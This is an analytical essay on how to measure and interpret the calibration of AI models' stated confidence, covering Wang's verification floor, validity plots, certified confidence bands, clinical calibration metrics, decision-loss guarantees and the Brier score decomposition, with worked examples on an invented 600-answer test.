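Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that limits on measuring calibration already undermine many published results. The central claim concerns how accurately anyone can estimate true ECE from *m* marked answers when the model is wrong on a share ε of them. Wang assumes that the calibration gap changes by at most *L* times any change in confidence. The best possible estimator then has a typical error, on the hardest curve allowed, proportional to

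$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The formula comes from balancing the two biases of binned ECE. With *B* bins, the gap can vary by at most *L*/*B* within a bin, which limits the error from cancellation. The noise is about √(εB/m). *L*/*B* equals this noise when *B* is (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and both are then (Lε/m)^(1/3).

Wang calls this value the verification floor and computes it for well-known benchmarks with *L* = 1. These are some of the results:

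| Benchmark | Questions | Assumed error rate | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 15% | 0.022 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 8% | 0.039 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 40% | 0.079 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 70% | 0.112 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 50% | 0.136 |

Wang recommends reporting the floor beside any calibration claim and treating smaller differences between models as ties.

These figures are uncertain because the theory gives only a rate, which leaves an unknown constant in front of the formula. The table sets that constant to 1. The slope *L* is also hard to measure. For Llama-3.1-405B on MMLU, Wang estimates it at 1.41, with an interval from 1.13 to 3.02.

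The claim that no estimator can do better has a larger gap. Wang's lower bound is smaller than the floor by some power of log *m*, and Wang only conjectures that this factor is unnecessary. On MMLU, log *m* is about 9.5, so even dividing by log *m* just once would reduce the floor from 0.022 to 0.002.

The written proof is also incomplete. Its steps lead to a lower bound proportional to √(ε/m), with no *L* and no cube root. An alternative proof in the appendix compares many possible curves that all have the same calibration error. An estimator that always reported that value would be right for every curve, so the comparison can't show that calibration error is hard to estimate. The cube-root rate may still be correct, since Wang builds on a 1999 result about a similar problem.

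Under the formula, better models need fewer answers to audit at a fixed precision. A precision of 0.02 takes 20,000 answers if the model is wrong 16% of the time and 2,500 if it is wrong 2% of the time. Wang's summary of the theory, "better models are harder to audit", holds only if the auditor wants a precision equal to the model's error rate, which takes about 40 answers in the first case and 2,500 in the second.

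### What a worst-case floor means for one result

This kind of floor applies to the hardest curve that the assumptions allow, and a particular model's ECE may be much easier to measure. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so an estimator doesn't have to determine the direction of each gap. On MMLU, 14,042 answers are enough to measure that difference to within about 0.006.

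Wang's own results include a likely case, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen3-Next-80B on MMLU. Llama-3.1-405B had an ECE of 0.118, with a bootstrap interval from 0.113 to 0.124, and Qwen3-Next-80B had an ECE of 0.143, with an interval from 0.137 to 0.149. The bootstrap is less of a concern here because both errors are large. Wang estimates a slope of 2.45 for Qwen3-Next-80B, which raises its floor from about 0.022 to 0.031. The difference of 0.025 between the models is below the raised floor, so they tie under Wang's rule even though their intervals are far apart.

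Wang's lower bound also doesn't apply to models that state only a few confidence values, because it assumes that the confidences are spread continuously over some range. The experiments use internal word probabilities, which are continuous. For a fixed list of stated values, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of answers rather than the cube root.

Some of Wang's most striking figures come from comparing differences in accuracy with a floor for calibration error, which is the wrong floor. One is the report that 77% of comparisons between three models on the 57 MMLU subjects are noise. In professional law, which has 1,534 questions, the largest accuracy difference was 0.040. Wang counts it as noise because the calibration floor is 0.175, but Wang's formula for accuracy gives a floor of about 0.02.

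An ECE estimate below the noise floor can still be informative. Wang opens with a well-known ECE of 0.012 for an image classifier on CIFAR-100 and describes it as below the floor. That classifier may well be indistinguishable from a perfectly calibrated one. But if the floor measures how far off the estimate could be, a low estimate still suggests that the true error is at most a few hundredths. That is good enough for many purposes, and reporting an upper bound would make it explicit.

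Wang also proposes choosing which answers to mark. An evaluator can easily collect a model's confidences on many questions, then mark only the answers that would reduce uncertainty the most. Wang argues that the error then shrinks in proportion to √(ε/m), whatever the slope *L*. With 2,000 marked MMLU answers, the estimates of three models' calibration error were off by 0.008 to 0.009 on average.

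Wang's theorem about evaluation without labels has a much simpler proof. A perfectly calibrated model and one with a gap of 1 everywhere could produce exactly the same answers and confidences. An estimator that uses only those, without labels for which answers are correct, must give both models the same ECE, so its estimate is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

The example is impossible as written, because a gap of 1 would push accuracy above 100% at any confidence above zero. Comparing the calibrated model with one that is always wrong fixes this. The two ECEs then differ by the mean confidence, so the worst-case error is at least half the mean confidence. In the invented test, the mean confidence is 86.3%, so the worst-case error is at least 0.43.

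Wang concludes that a language model acting as a judge, however capable, cannot assess another model's calibration without labels. This is true only if the evaluator has no independent evidence about the judge. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge has the known solution, which is a label. The theorem also doesn't cover a judge whose error rates the evaluator has measured on human-graded answers, because that judge's verdicts would differ between the calibrated model and the one that is always wrong.

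To support the theorem, Wang reports no significant correlation between a model's confidence and the size of its calibration gap in 89% of 14 combinations of benchmark and model. Each correlation is calculated across bins, and some combinations had very few bins. For example, one correlation of −0.50 has a p-value of 0.67, which is what three bins would give. With so few bins, even a strong correlation would usually not be significant.

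## Drawing and reading a validity plot

An upper bound on ECE limits the average gap, but not how the gaps are spread over the answers. Suppose one model is off by 5 points on every answer, while another is perfectly calibrated on nine answers in ten and off by 50 points on the rest. Both have a true ECE of 0.05. Most users could accept the first model, whose "90%" means 85% or 95%. The second might state 90% confidence in answers that are right only 40% of the time.

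Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, introduced a curve that separates the two. For every tolerance ε between 0 and 1, the validity curve gives the share of answers whose absolute calibration gap is at most ε:

$$V(\varepsilon)=\Pr\big(\,|\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)]-f(X)|\le\varepsilon\,\big).$$

For the model that is off by 5 points everywhere, V is 0 until ε reaches 0.05 and then jumps to 1. For the other model, V is 0.9 until ε reaches 0.50 and then jumps to 1. A perfectly calibrated model has V = 1 from the start, so a higher curve is better. Because these two curves cross, neither model is better at every tolerance.

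### From marked answers to the plot

The curve describes the whole population of questions. A validity plot estimates it from a test set. The evaluator groups the answers and finds each group's absolute gap, as for plug-in ECE, then gives every answer the gap of its group and plots, for each ε, the share of answers whose gap is at most ε. With n_k answers at confidence c_k and an observed accuracy of ȳ_k there, the result is

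$$\hat V(\varepsilon)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\mathbf 1\big\{|\bar y_k-c_k|\le\varepsilon\big\},$$

where the last factor is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The invented test of 600 answers gives a plot with three jumps:

| Tolerance ε | Stated confidences whose gap equals ε | Share of answers within ε |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.04 | none | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.87 |
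| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1 |

Each jump's position shows the size of a gap, and its height shows the share of answers with that gap. Gupta and Ramdas consider this an advantage over reliability diagrams, which need a separate histogram to show how many answers each point represents. Their example has ten equally filled bins with gaps from 0.0015 to 0.071. They conclude from the plot that "for 90% of the test points, the miscalibration is at most 0.04". The average gap across all ten bins is about 0.023, and the bin with the largest gap accounts for almost a third of it.

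### The area above the curve is the ECE

The validity curve contains the true ECE as an area. An answer with a gap of 0.20 is outside the tolerance for every ε from 0 up to 0.20, and inside it from there on. It is therefore outside for a stretch of length 0.20, which is its gap. At any given ε, the height of the region above the curve is the share of answers outside the tolerance. Adding up these heights over all ε gives the average length of the stretches, which is the average gap. In symbols,

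$$\text{true ECE}=\int_0^1\Pr(\text{gap}>\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=1-\int_0^1 V(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

The same argument applies to the estimates. For the 600 answers, the region above the plot consists of three rectangles. Their areas are 0.04 × 1, 0.01 × 0.833 and 0.15 × 0.133, which add up to 0.068, the plug-in ECE.

The curve also determines the RMS error, because its square, the average squared gap, equals the integral of 2ε(1 − V(ε)). For the 600 answers this integral is 0.00735, as before. The two summary numbers are not enough to reconstruct the curve.

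The identity holds when the plot and the ECE use the same groups. Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability*, object to bins because averaging the confidences within a bin amounts to testing a different model. They compare each confidence with the share of correct labels among the ten test items closest to it in confidence, and take the area under the resulting validity plot. They compared four ways of producing calibrated scores on 36 datasets. A simple decision tree was best or tied for best on 21 datasets by binned ECE but on only 7 by this area, although in theory the two measure the same thing.

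Neither count is strong evidence about the decision tree. Each test set was a tenth of its dataset, so the smallest had about 15 items. With only ten neighbours, even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 80% of the time would show an average gap of about 0.10. The method would also waste data if applied to stated confidences. If 1,300 answers share the value 95, each estimate would use only ten of them.

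### What the average hid, and what the plot hides

The plot for the invented test shows that 87% of the answers have observed gaps of 0.05 or less and that the other 13% are off by 0.20. Someone told only that the ECE was 0.068 might have planned for errors of about seven points everywhere, though no answer has a gap of that size.

The plot doesn't show that the 20-point gap is at a stated confidence of 1.00, which is the worst place for it if a team lets the most confident answers skip human review. A model with the same gap on 80 answers at a stated confidence of 0.50 could have an identical plot, but that team would send those answers to a reviewer anyway.

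The validity plot also doesn't show the direction of the gap. If the 160 answers at 0.90 in the invented test were right 95% of the time instead of 85%, the plot would stay the same, though the model would now be too cautious there. Gupta and Ramdas acknowledge both omissions. Summary numbers also leave out the direction. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that a model that overestimates some risks and underestimates others is easy to spot on a calibration plot (another name for a reliability diagram) but not in a summary number.

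An evaluator can see roughly where on the confidence scale the errors occur by drawing the plot for only part of the scale. Among the 240 answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 or more, two thirds have a calibration error of at most 0.05 and one third have an error of 0.20. These are the answers that matter to a team with a review threshold of 95%, and the plot for all 600 answers makes them look better calibrated than they are.

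### The credit-default experiment

Gupta and Ramdas designed the plot to compare recalibration methods, which adjust a model's scores after training. They studied histogram binning, which sorts the scores into equal-count bins and replaces each score with the share of positive cases in its bin. One version uses half the data to place the bin edges and the other half to estimate the shares, while the second version uses all the data for both.

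They tried both on a public dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, predicting each customer's probability of default. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 customers and adjusted its scores on another 5,000. They then drew a calibration sample of up to 10,000 customers and a separate test set of 5,000 from the remaining 15,000, built ten bins from the calibration sample, and computed a validity plot on the test set. They did this 100 times and averaged the plots.

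With 1,000 calibration customers, about 63% of test customers were within a gap of 0.05 for the version that splits its data, compared with about 79% for the version that uses all its data. The plots also showed how cautious the existing theory was. To guarantee that 90% of cases lie within 0.10, the theory required about 17,500 calibration customers for the splitting version, but 1,000 were enough in the experiment. The other version needed 500 in the experiment, and Gupta and Ramdas prove that 1,500 always suffice.

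An evaluation report audits one fixed model, usually on a single test set, with no calibration sample to redraw. In the experiment, by contrast, V is a probability over both the customers and the calibration samples, and the curves are smooth because they average 100 plots. A single audit produces a staircase like the one for the 600 answers. The experiment's error bars don't apply to a single audit either, because Gupta and Ramdas show the standard deviation of the mean over 100 repetitions, which is about a tenth of the standard deviation of a single plot.

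One suggestion for an evaluator with a single test set is to smooth the plot by averaging over bootstrap samples. This makes the plot look better but worsens the estimate, because each resample adds noise to gaps between confidence and accuracy that are already noisy. For a perfectly calibrated model with 500 answers in ten bins and an accuracy of 80%, it would raise the share of answers that appear to be off by more than 5 percentage points from 38% to about 53%.

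Gupta and Ramdas also draw stricter plots, called conditional validity plots. At each ε, these show the share of repetitions in which every bin has a gap of at most ε, so a repetition fails if even one bin exceeds ε. In their results, two other recalibration methods, isotonic regression and equal-width binning, did well on the ordinary plot but badly on the conditional one. Both tend to produce some bins with many customers and small gaps and others with few customers and large gaps, and the bins with few customers barely affect the ordinary plot.

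In an audit of one model on one test set, the conditional plot shows only the largest observed gap. The curve is 0 below that gap and 1 from there on, so for the 600 answers it jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.20.

### Noise in the plot

A validity plot is affected by the same noise that biases plug-in ECE. In the earlier example, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 80% of the time is tested on 500 answers in ten bins of 50. Its true curve is 1 everywhere. A bin appears to be off by more than 5 points if it has fewer than 38 or more than 42 correct answers, which happens about 38% of the time. On average, the plot therefore shows about 38% of the answers as off by that much when none of them are. With 2,500 answers in the same ten bins, the figure is about 5%.

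This bias appeared in the credit experiment. With 7,000 calibration customers, the validity plot fell in places below the minimum that Gupta and Ramdas had proved for the method. They attribute this to estimation error and conclude that 5,000 test customers were too few to verify such a precise theorem.

They describe the plot as lying below the true curve on average. This is right for the area under the curve, since plug-in ECE overestimates the true error on average, but not for every tolerance. Suppose the model with 500 answers has a true gap of exactly 0.05 in every bin, because it states 85% and is right 80% of the time. No answer is truly within 0.04, yet the plot will show about 40% of them within 0.04 by chance. Noise makes some observed gaps larger than the true gap and others smaller, and some of the smaller ones fall within the tolerance. A reader therefore can't treat the plotted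 share of answers within a given ε as a cautious estimate of the true share.

Gupta and Ramdas also argue that the plots are reliable for comparisons because the noise is very unlikely to help some methods and hurt others. That is reasonable for methods with the same ten bins and the same test set, but language models differ in how many confidence values they use, and this affects the noise. With 500 answers and an accuracy of 80%, a perfectly calibrated model that spreads its answers over five confidence values would appear to be off by more than 5 points on about 17% of them, compared with about 45% if it used twenty values.

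A useful reference is the plot that a calibrated model would show on the same test, which an evaluator can simulate in the same way as the noise floor. For the 600 answers, the comparison at three tolerances comes out as follows:

| Tolerance ε | Observed share within ε | Expected share for a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The model looks almost perfectly calibrated at a tolerance of 0.05 but very badly calibrated at 0.04, because four rows of the invented test have gaps of exactly 0.05. Since the plot can change this much when the tolerance changes by 0.01, an evaluator who quotes a single figure from it should choose the tolerance before seeing the marks.

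### A lower confidence band

To certify a statement such as "at least 80% of answers are within 0.10", the evaluator needs a lower limit on the curve. Gupta and Ramdas's proof for histogram binning suggests how to build one. They bound the error in each bin, then divide the allowed probability of failure among the bins so that all the bounds hold at once. In their setting, the recalibrated score is the bin's observed share, so the observed gap is zero and only the sampling error remains. The evaluator has to add the observed gap to that sampling error.

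For a model with *B* stated confidence values, the procedure is this.

1. Compute a confidence interval for the true accuracy at each value, with an error probability of 0.05/*B*.
2. Find the point of the interval farthest from the stated confidence. The distance is an upper limit on the gap at that value.
3. Draw the validity plot again, using these upper limits instead of the observed gaps.

With probability at least 95%, every true gap is below its limit. When this holds, the new plot lies at or below the true curve for every ε, so the evaluator can choose a tolerance after seeing the plot without weakening the guarantee.

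The table applies this to the 600 answers using Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard exact method for proportions. It lists the values in order of their limits, which are rounded up.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Observed gap | Upper limit on the gap | Certified share within that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 160 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 160 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
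| 0.70 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 1.00 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

On the plot, 87% of the answers were within 0.05. We can use the band to certify about half of them within 0.14 and 87% within 0.26, but none within 0.05.

Gupta and Ramdas tried Clopper–Pearson intervals instead of the simpler Hoeffding bound in their theoretical curve and found almost no difference. The choice matters more here because the accuracies are closer to 1, where Clopper–Pearson intervals are narrower, while the Hoeffding bound depends only on the number of answers. At 0.95, Hoeffding's bound would raise the limit from 0.13 to 0.19.

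Certifying the whole curve takes more data than certifying the average. The area above the band is itself an upper bound on the calibration error, and it comes to 0.19, while the direct bound on the average was 0.118 for the same 600 answers. Chance errors in different groups partly offset each other in an average, but the band has to allow for a large error in any one of them. With Hoeffding's bound, the margin for a group of n_k answers is

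$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/0.05)}{2n_k}} .$$

With six equally common values, reducing this margin to 0.05 takes about 1,100 answers per value, or 6,600 in total. The average has the same margin with 600 answers.

Clustering again helps for common values but leaves rare ones almost unconstrained. For GPT-5.2 in Dai and Wang's test, the margin would be about 0.05 at its most common value, 95, which is small enough to be useful, but the typical margin at its 18 rarest values would be 0.36. The band would rise quickly over the common values and then stay flat, and about 15% of the answers would be certified only at tolerances too large to be useful.

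Like the bound of 0.118, the band covers only the mix of confidences in the test. To extend it to the population, the evaluator can lower the whole band by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result for distribution curves. For 600 answers and δ = 0.05, the band drops by 0.05, and the total chance of failure rises to 10%. The lowered band reaches at most 0.95, because a sample of 600 can't rule out that the model sometimes uses a confidence value that never appeared in the sample.

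As with the bound on the average, the answers must be independent and grouped by exact confidence value.

### E50, E90 and Emax

Clinical researchers have long reported points on this curve under other names. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, fit a smooth curve of observed risk against predicted risk and measure its distance from the diagonal for every patient. The mean distance is the ICI, the median is E50, the 90th percentile is E90, and the maximum is Emax, which the statistician Frank Harrell had proposed earlier.

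Apart from the smoothing, the ICI is the area above the validity curve. E50, E90 and Emax are the tolerances at which V reaches 0.5, 0.9 and 1. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* computes an equivalent of the ICI from 100 bins, because smoothing was too slow for that project. The formula is the same as for plug-in ECE, though the paper doesn't use that name.

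For the 600 answers, the average gap is 0.068, E50 is 0.05, and both E90 and Emax are 0.20. When the gaps take only a few distinct values, a small change in the share of answers at each confidence level can change a percentile sharply. E90 is 0.20 because the answers at 1.00 make up 13% of the test. If they made up 9%, E90 would be 0.05, even though the gap at 1.00 would be the same.

Two curves from real data cross in Austin and Steyerberg's main example. They trained several models to predict death within 30 days, using data from 9,298 patients admitted to hospital with heart attacks, and tested them on 6,932 later patients. The table compares a logistic regression with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and gives 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets.

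| Measure | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| ICI (mean gap) | 0.014 (0.008–0.024) | 0.027 (0.020–0.036) |
| E50 | 0.007 (0.003–0.014) | 0.024 (0.007–0.032) |
| E90 | 0.023 (0.009–0.065) | 0.063 (0.046–0.098) |
| Emax | 0.238 (0.083–0.452) | 0.066 (0.054–0.239) |

The logistic regression was better calibrated for most patients and much worse for a few. Austin and Steyerberg could not tell from the ordinary calibration curves which model was better, partly because those curves give as much space to rare predictions as to common ones.

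They then split the patients by predicted risk and found the large gap of 0.238 among those with a predicted risk above 10%. For patients with a predicted risk of up to 5%, the logistic regression was never off by more than 0.007.

The maximum is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The interval for the logistic regression's Emax is 0.083 to 0.452, and replacing one smoothing routine with a similar one lowered the estimate from 0.238 to 0.158, while the ICI moved only from 0.014 to 0.013. The largest gap tends to be where chance has added the most error. In the example of a perfectly calibrated model with 500 answers in ten bins, the largest observed gap would typically be about 0.10. A large Emax based on a handful of answers is a reason to collect more answers at that confidence before drawing a conclusion.

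Austin and Steyerberg intend the measures mainly for choosing between models. To judge a single model, they write, someone would have to specify the largest acceptable value. That value depends on the clinical setting and the consequences of inaccurate predictions, and they reject a universal threshold. Some clinical reports still give these measures for a single model. For example, *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* gives the ICI, E90 and Emax with its calibration plot. The measures are easy to compute in the statistical language R, where one function in *Package 'pmcalibration'* returns the mean, median, 90th percentile and maximum of the same list of gaps.

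### The other plots called validity plots

Searches for "validity plot" or "validity curve" mostly turn up a different plot, from conformal prediction. There, a model answers with a set of possible labels instead of one label, and the user chooses how often the set may miss the true one. This chosen error rate is the significance level, usually also written ε. A conformal predictor is valid if its actual error rate doesn't exceed the chosen one.

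A validity plot usually shows the observed error rate against the significance level. *Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction* calls this a calibration plot and summarizes the distance from the diagonal as a root-mean-square deviation. *A novel Deep Learning approach for one-step Conformal Prediction approximation* (2022) calls the diagonal the ideal validity curve. Other work plots coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label. *What determined match outcomes at the 2026 FIFA World Cup* labels such a plot "validity" and finds average coverage of 88.5% against a target of 90%.

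Both kinds of plot have ε on the horizontal axis and a share between 0 and 1 on the vertical, but a good result looks different on each. A valid conformal predictor follows the diagonal. On Gupta and Ramdas's plot, a good model's curve rises almost immediately to the top left corner. A diagonal curve on that plot would mean that the gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 1, giving an ECE of 0.5.

A third term, "Conditional Validity Profile", is easy to confuse with "validity plot". *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) defines it as a curve that shows how a conformal predictor's coverage varies from one kind of input to another. A companion index averages the absolute difference between the estimated local coverage and the target. The calculation resembles ECE, but it compares every input with the same target, such as 90%, while ECE compares accuracy with the model's stated confidence.

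## What a low calibration error promises to someone who acts on the confidence

People usually act on a stated confidence by comparing it with a threshold. For example, a team might publish an answer when the stated confidence is at least 95% and have someone check it otherwise. The best argument for ECE is a theorem about such decisions. Whatever the threshold, a team that trusts the stated confidences loses at most the true ECE compared with a team that acts on the true accuracy at each stated confidence.

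### Why the loss cannot exceed the ECE

Rossellini and colleagues prove the theorem for a choice between two actions, such as accepting an answer and reviewing it. Accepting a wrong answer costs τ and reviewing a right one costs 1 − τ, so the two costs add up to 1. Let R(f; τ) be the average cost of accepting whenever the stated confidence *f* is at least τ. The theorem compares this with the best possible rereading of the confidences, where a rereading is a rule *h* that replaces each stated confidence with another number before applying the threshold:

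$$R(f;\tau)-\inf_h R(h\circ f;\tau)\;\le\;\text{true ECE}.$$

For answers with stated confidence *c* and true accuracy *a*, accepting has an average loss of τ(1 − a) per answer, and reviewing has an average loss of (1 − τ)a. The first loss minus the second is τ − a, so accepting is better when *a* is above τ, and the wrong choice adds |a − τ| to the loss per answer. Someone who goes by *c* makes the wrong choice only if *c* and *a* are on opposite sides of τ. In that case τ lies between them, so |a − τ| is at most |a − c|, which is the calibration gap. The average extra loss therefore can't exceed the average gap.

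Suppose a review takes one minute and finds any error, while a missed error takes 20 minutes to repair. Reviewing an answer saves time on average when its chance of being wrong is above one in twenty, so the threshold for accepting an answer without review is 0.95. In the invented test of 600 answers, the team accepts the 240 answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 or 1.00. If the observed accuracies are the true ones, 32 of those answers are wrong and take 640 minutes to repair. Reviewing the other 360 brings the total to 1,000 minutes. But accuracy is below 95% in every row, so under the best rereading of the stated confidence the team reviews every answer, which takes 600 minutes.

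The team loses 400 minutes by trusting the model, and the theorem allows for a loss of up to 820. A missed error takes 19 minutes more than a review would have, and a needless review wastes one minute. The limit is the sum of these, 20 minutes, multiplied by the ECE of 0.068 and by 600 answers. At a threshold of 0.60 the team would lose nothing, because no row's stated confidence and accuracy are on opposite sides of 0.60.

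The guarantee uses the true ECE, which the team can only bound. The certified bound from these 600 answers was 0.168, which translates into a possible loss of 3.4 minutes per answer. Reviewing everything takes only one minute per answer, so this bound doesn't help. To limit the loss to six seconds per answer, the team would need a certified ECE of 0.005, and shrinking the margin alone to that size takes about 240,000 independent answers. A team with one fixed threshold can instead count the errors above it, which needs fewer answers. Here 32 of 240 were wrong, or 13%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 18%, which is enough to show that the model misses the 5% target.

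ECE covers every threshold at once, as well as decisions with more than two options. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Hu and Wu that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loss from trusting the confidences is at most twice the true ECE in any decision problem, and at least the square of the ECE in some decision problem. For an ECE of 0.068, the worst-case loss is therefore between 0.005 and 0.137.

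The guarantee applies to whoever enforces the threshold, and a model deciding for itself whether to answer may not enforce one. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* raises the penalty for wrong answers and finds that the models remain about as well calibrated as before but fail to abstain when they should.

### The same confidence for every answer

The theorem compares a model's confidences only with reinterpretations of those same confidences. If the confidences contain no information, no reinterpretation can improve on them, so the guarantee holds trivially.

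If the model had stated 0.80 for all 600 answers, its plug-in ECE would have been 0.002, about a fortieth of the actual 0.068, because its accuracy was 80.2%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about RMS error, which is exactly zero when a model always states a confidence equal to its accuracy.

AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if every answer has the same confidence and 1 if every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. For the 600 answers it is 0.63, so the model's confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, but only weakly.

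Whether that information is worth having depends on the time involved. The table gives the total minutes for the 600 answers, again assuming that a review takes one minute.

| Time to repair a missed error | Threshold | Trusting the model's confidences | Trusting a constant 0.80 | Best rereading of the model's confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.75 | 420 | 476 | 420 |
| 20 minutes | 0.95 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |

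When errors waste little time, using the model's own confidences saves 56 minutes compared with using the constant, even though their ECE is 40 times as large. When errors waste a lot of time, the model's overconfidence makes its confidences less useful than the constant. A lower ECE therefore doesn't mean that a model's confidences are more useful, even when the answers are the same.

### Random confidences

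Random numbers are another possible baseline, and Han and colleagues found that o3's confidences barely beat them on Humanity's Last Exam, with an error of 34% against 36%. That is a damaging result for o3, but beating random numbers would not have been impressive either. If the confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1 regardless of the answer, and the accuracy is *a*, the ECE is

$$a^2-a+\tfrac12,$$

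which is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.5 for one that is always right or always wrong. A constant confidence of 20% would have given o3 an error near zero on the same answers.

Scale's figures look slightly too low. RMS error can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. For o4-mini, that difference was about 59 points, but the listed error is 57. Random confidences on o3's answers should have scored about 41 instead of 36. Perhaps some answers were left out of the calculation. Since the random baseline is also too low, the finding that o3 barely beat it probably stands.

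Stated confidences may still be useful even if their ECE is worse than that of random numbers. Yang and colleagues found that the stated confidence of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had a higher ECE than random numbers on three of seven question sets, including TriviaQA (0.322 against 0.251) and GPQA (0.371 against 0.260). They then applied isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with an estimate of the accuracy at that confidence and never reverses the order of two answers. The ECE fell to 0.038 on TriviaQA and 0.045 on GPQA. This kind of correction can't separate answers that had the same stated confidence, so nearly all of the original error came from stating the wrong numbers, which is easy to fix.

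Miscalibrated confidences can be useful without correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, and finds all of them overconfident on average. Even Claude Sonnet 5 had an ECE of 0.108. But higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy. The study therefore uses the confidences only to sort answers into groups, which requires discrimination but not calibration, and estimates each group's accuracy by grading a sample.

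### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, responds to both calibration and discrimination. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the standard way to separate them. For answers with stated confidence c_k and accuracy a_k, the average squared difference is

$$a_k(1-c_k)^2+(1-a_k)c_k^2=(c_k-a_k)^2+a_k(1-a_k).$$

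The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true accuracy. Let w_k be the share of answers at c_k and ā the overall accuracy. Averaging over all the confidence values and rearranging gives

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}.$$

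The calibration part is the square of the RMS calibration error. The discrimination part measures how much accuracy varies between confidence values, and it is zero for a constant. Lower Brier scores are better, so discrimination counts in the model's favour. For the 600 answers, the parts are:

| | Model's confidences | Constant 0.80 | Each confidence replaced by its row's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
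| Calibration | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Discrimination | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Brier score | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.149 |

On this measure the model narrowly beats the constant, where ECE put it far behind.

The Brier score is also easier to estimate than ECE. It is a plain average over answers and needs no bins, so it has no upward bias and an ordinary margin of error works. Splitting the score into its parts does require bins, and noise then inflates calibration and discrimination by similar amounts, which cancel when one is subtracted from the other. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) adds that with wide bins the three parts don't quite sum to the Brier score, because confidences vary within a bin.

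Six hundred answers are not enough to show that these confidences score better than a constant. The model's score is better by 0.0027, and a difference that small takes a lot of data to establish. Treating the two scores as separate measurements gives the difference a margin of error of about ±0.030. Subtracting one score from the other answer by answer, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does when comparing models' forecasts, reduces the margin to about ±0.010, which is still larger than the difference.

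The Brier score's main weakness as a summary is that base uncertainty dominates it. Base uncertainty doesn't affect the ranking when several models forecast the same outside events, because it is the same for all of them, but it depends on a model's accuracy when each model states confidence in its own answers. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.0475, and so does a model that is right 5% of the time and always states 5%. Comparing models by Brier score therefore partly compares their accuracy, and treats being nearly always wrong as equivalent to being nearly always right.

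Reporting the parts separately avoids this and can reverse a conclusion based on ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares two recalibrated confidence signals on 842 questions for small Qwen models. The first is the model's stated confidence, given as one of five verbal labels, and the second is how often ten sampled answers agree.

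| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Discrimination part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence stays near the overall accuracy of 28%, which gives it half the ECE of agreement but also half the discrimination. Agreement is the better signal for deciding which answers to trust, though it takes about ten times as much compute.

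### Different risks at the same confidence

ECE and the calibration part of the Brier score group all answers with the same stated confidence together. Suppose a model states 0.95 on 1,000 questions, 50 of them about drug doses. It is right on 57% of the dose questions and 97% of the others. Overall accuracy is exactly 95%, so the calibration gap is zero, even though 43% of the dose answers are wrong.

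The decision guarantee doesn't help here. It compares the user with someone who sees only the stated confidence, but someone who also sees the topic would send the dose questions to review. It also holds only if every missed error takes the same time to fix. If fixing a wrong dose takes 2,000 minutes, fixing the 21 or 22 dose errors takes about 43,000 minutes, while reviewing all 1,000 answers would have taken 1,000.

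A validity plot can reveal a few large gaps that a small ECE hides. But neither the plot nor the ECE would show the problem with the dose questions, because the overall gap at 0.95 is zero.

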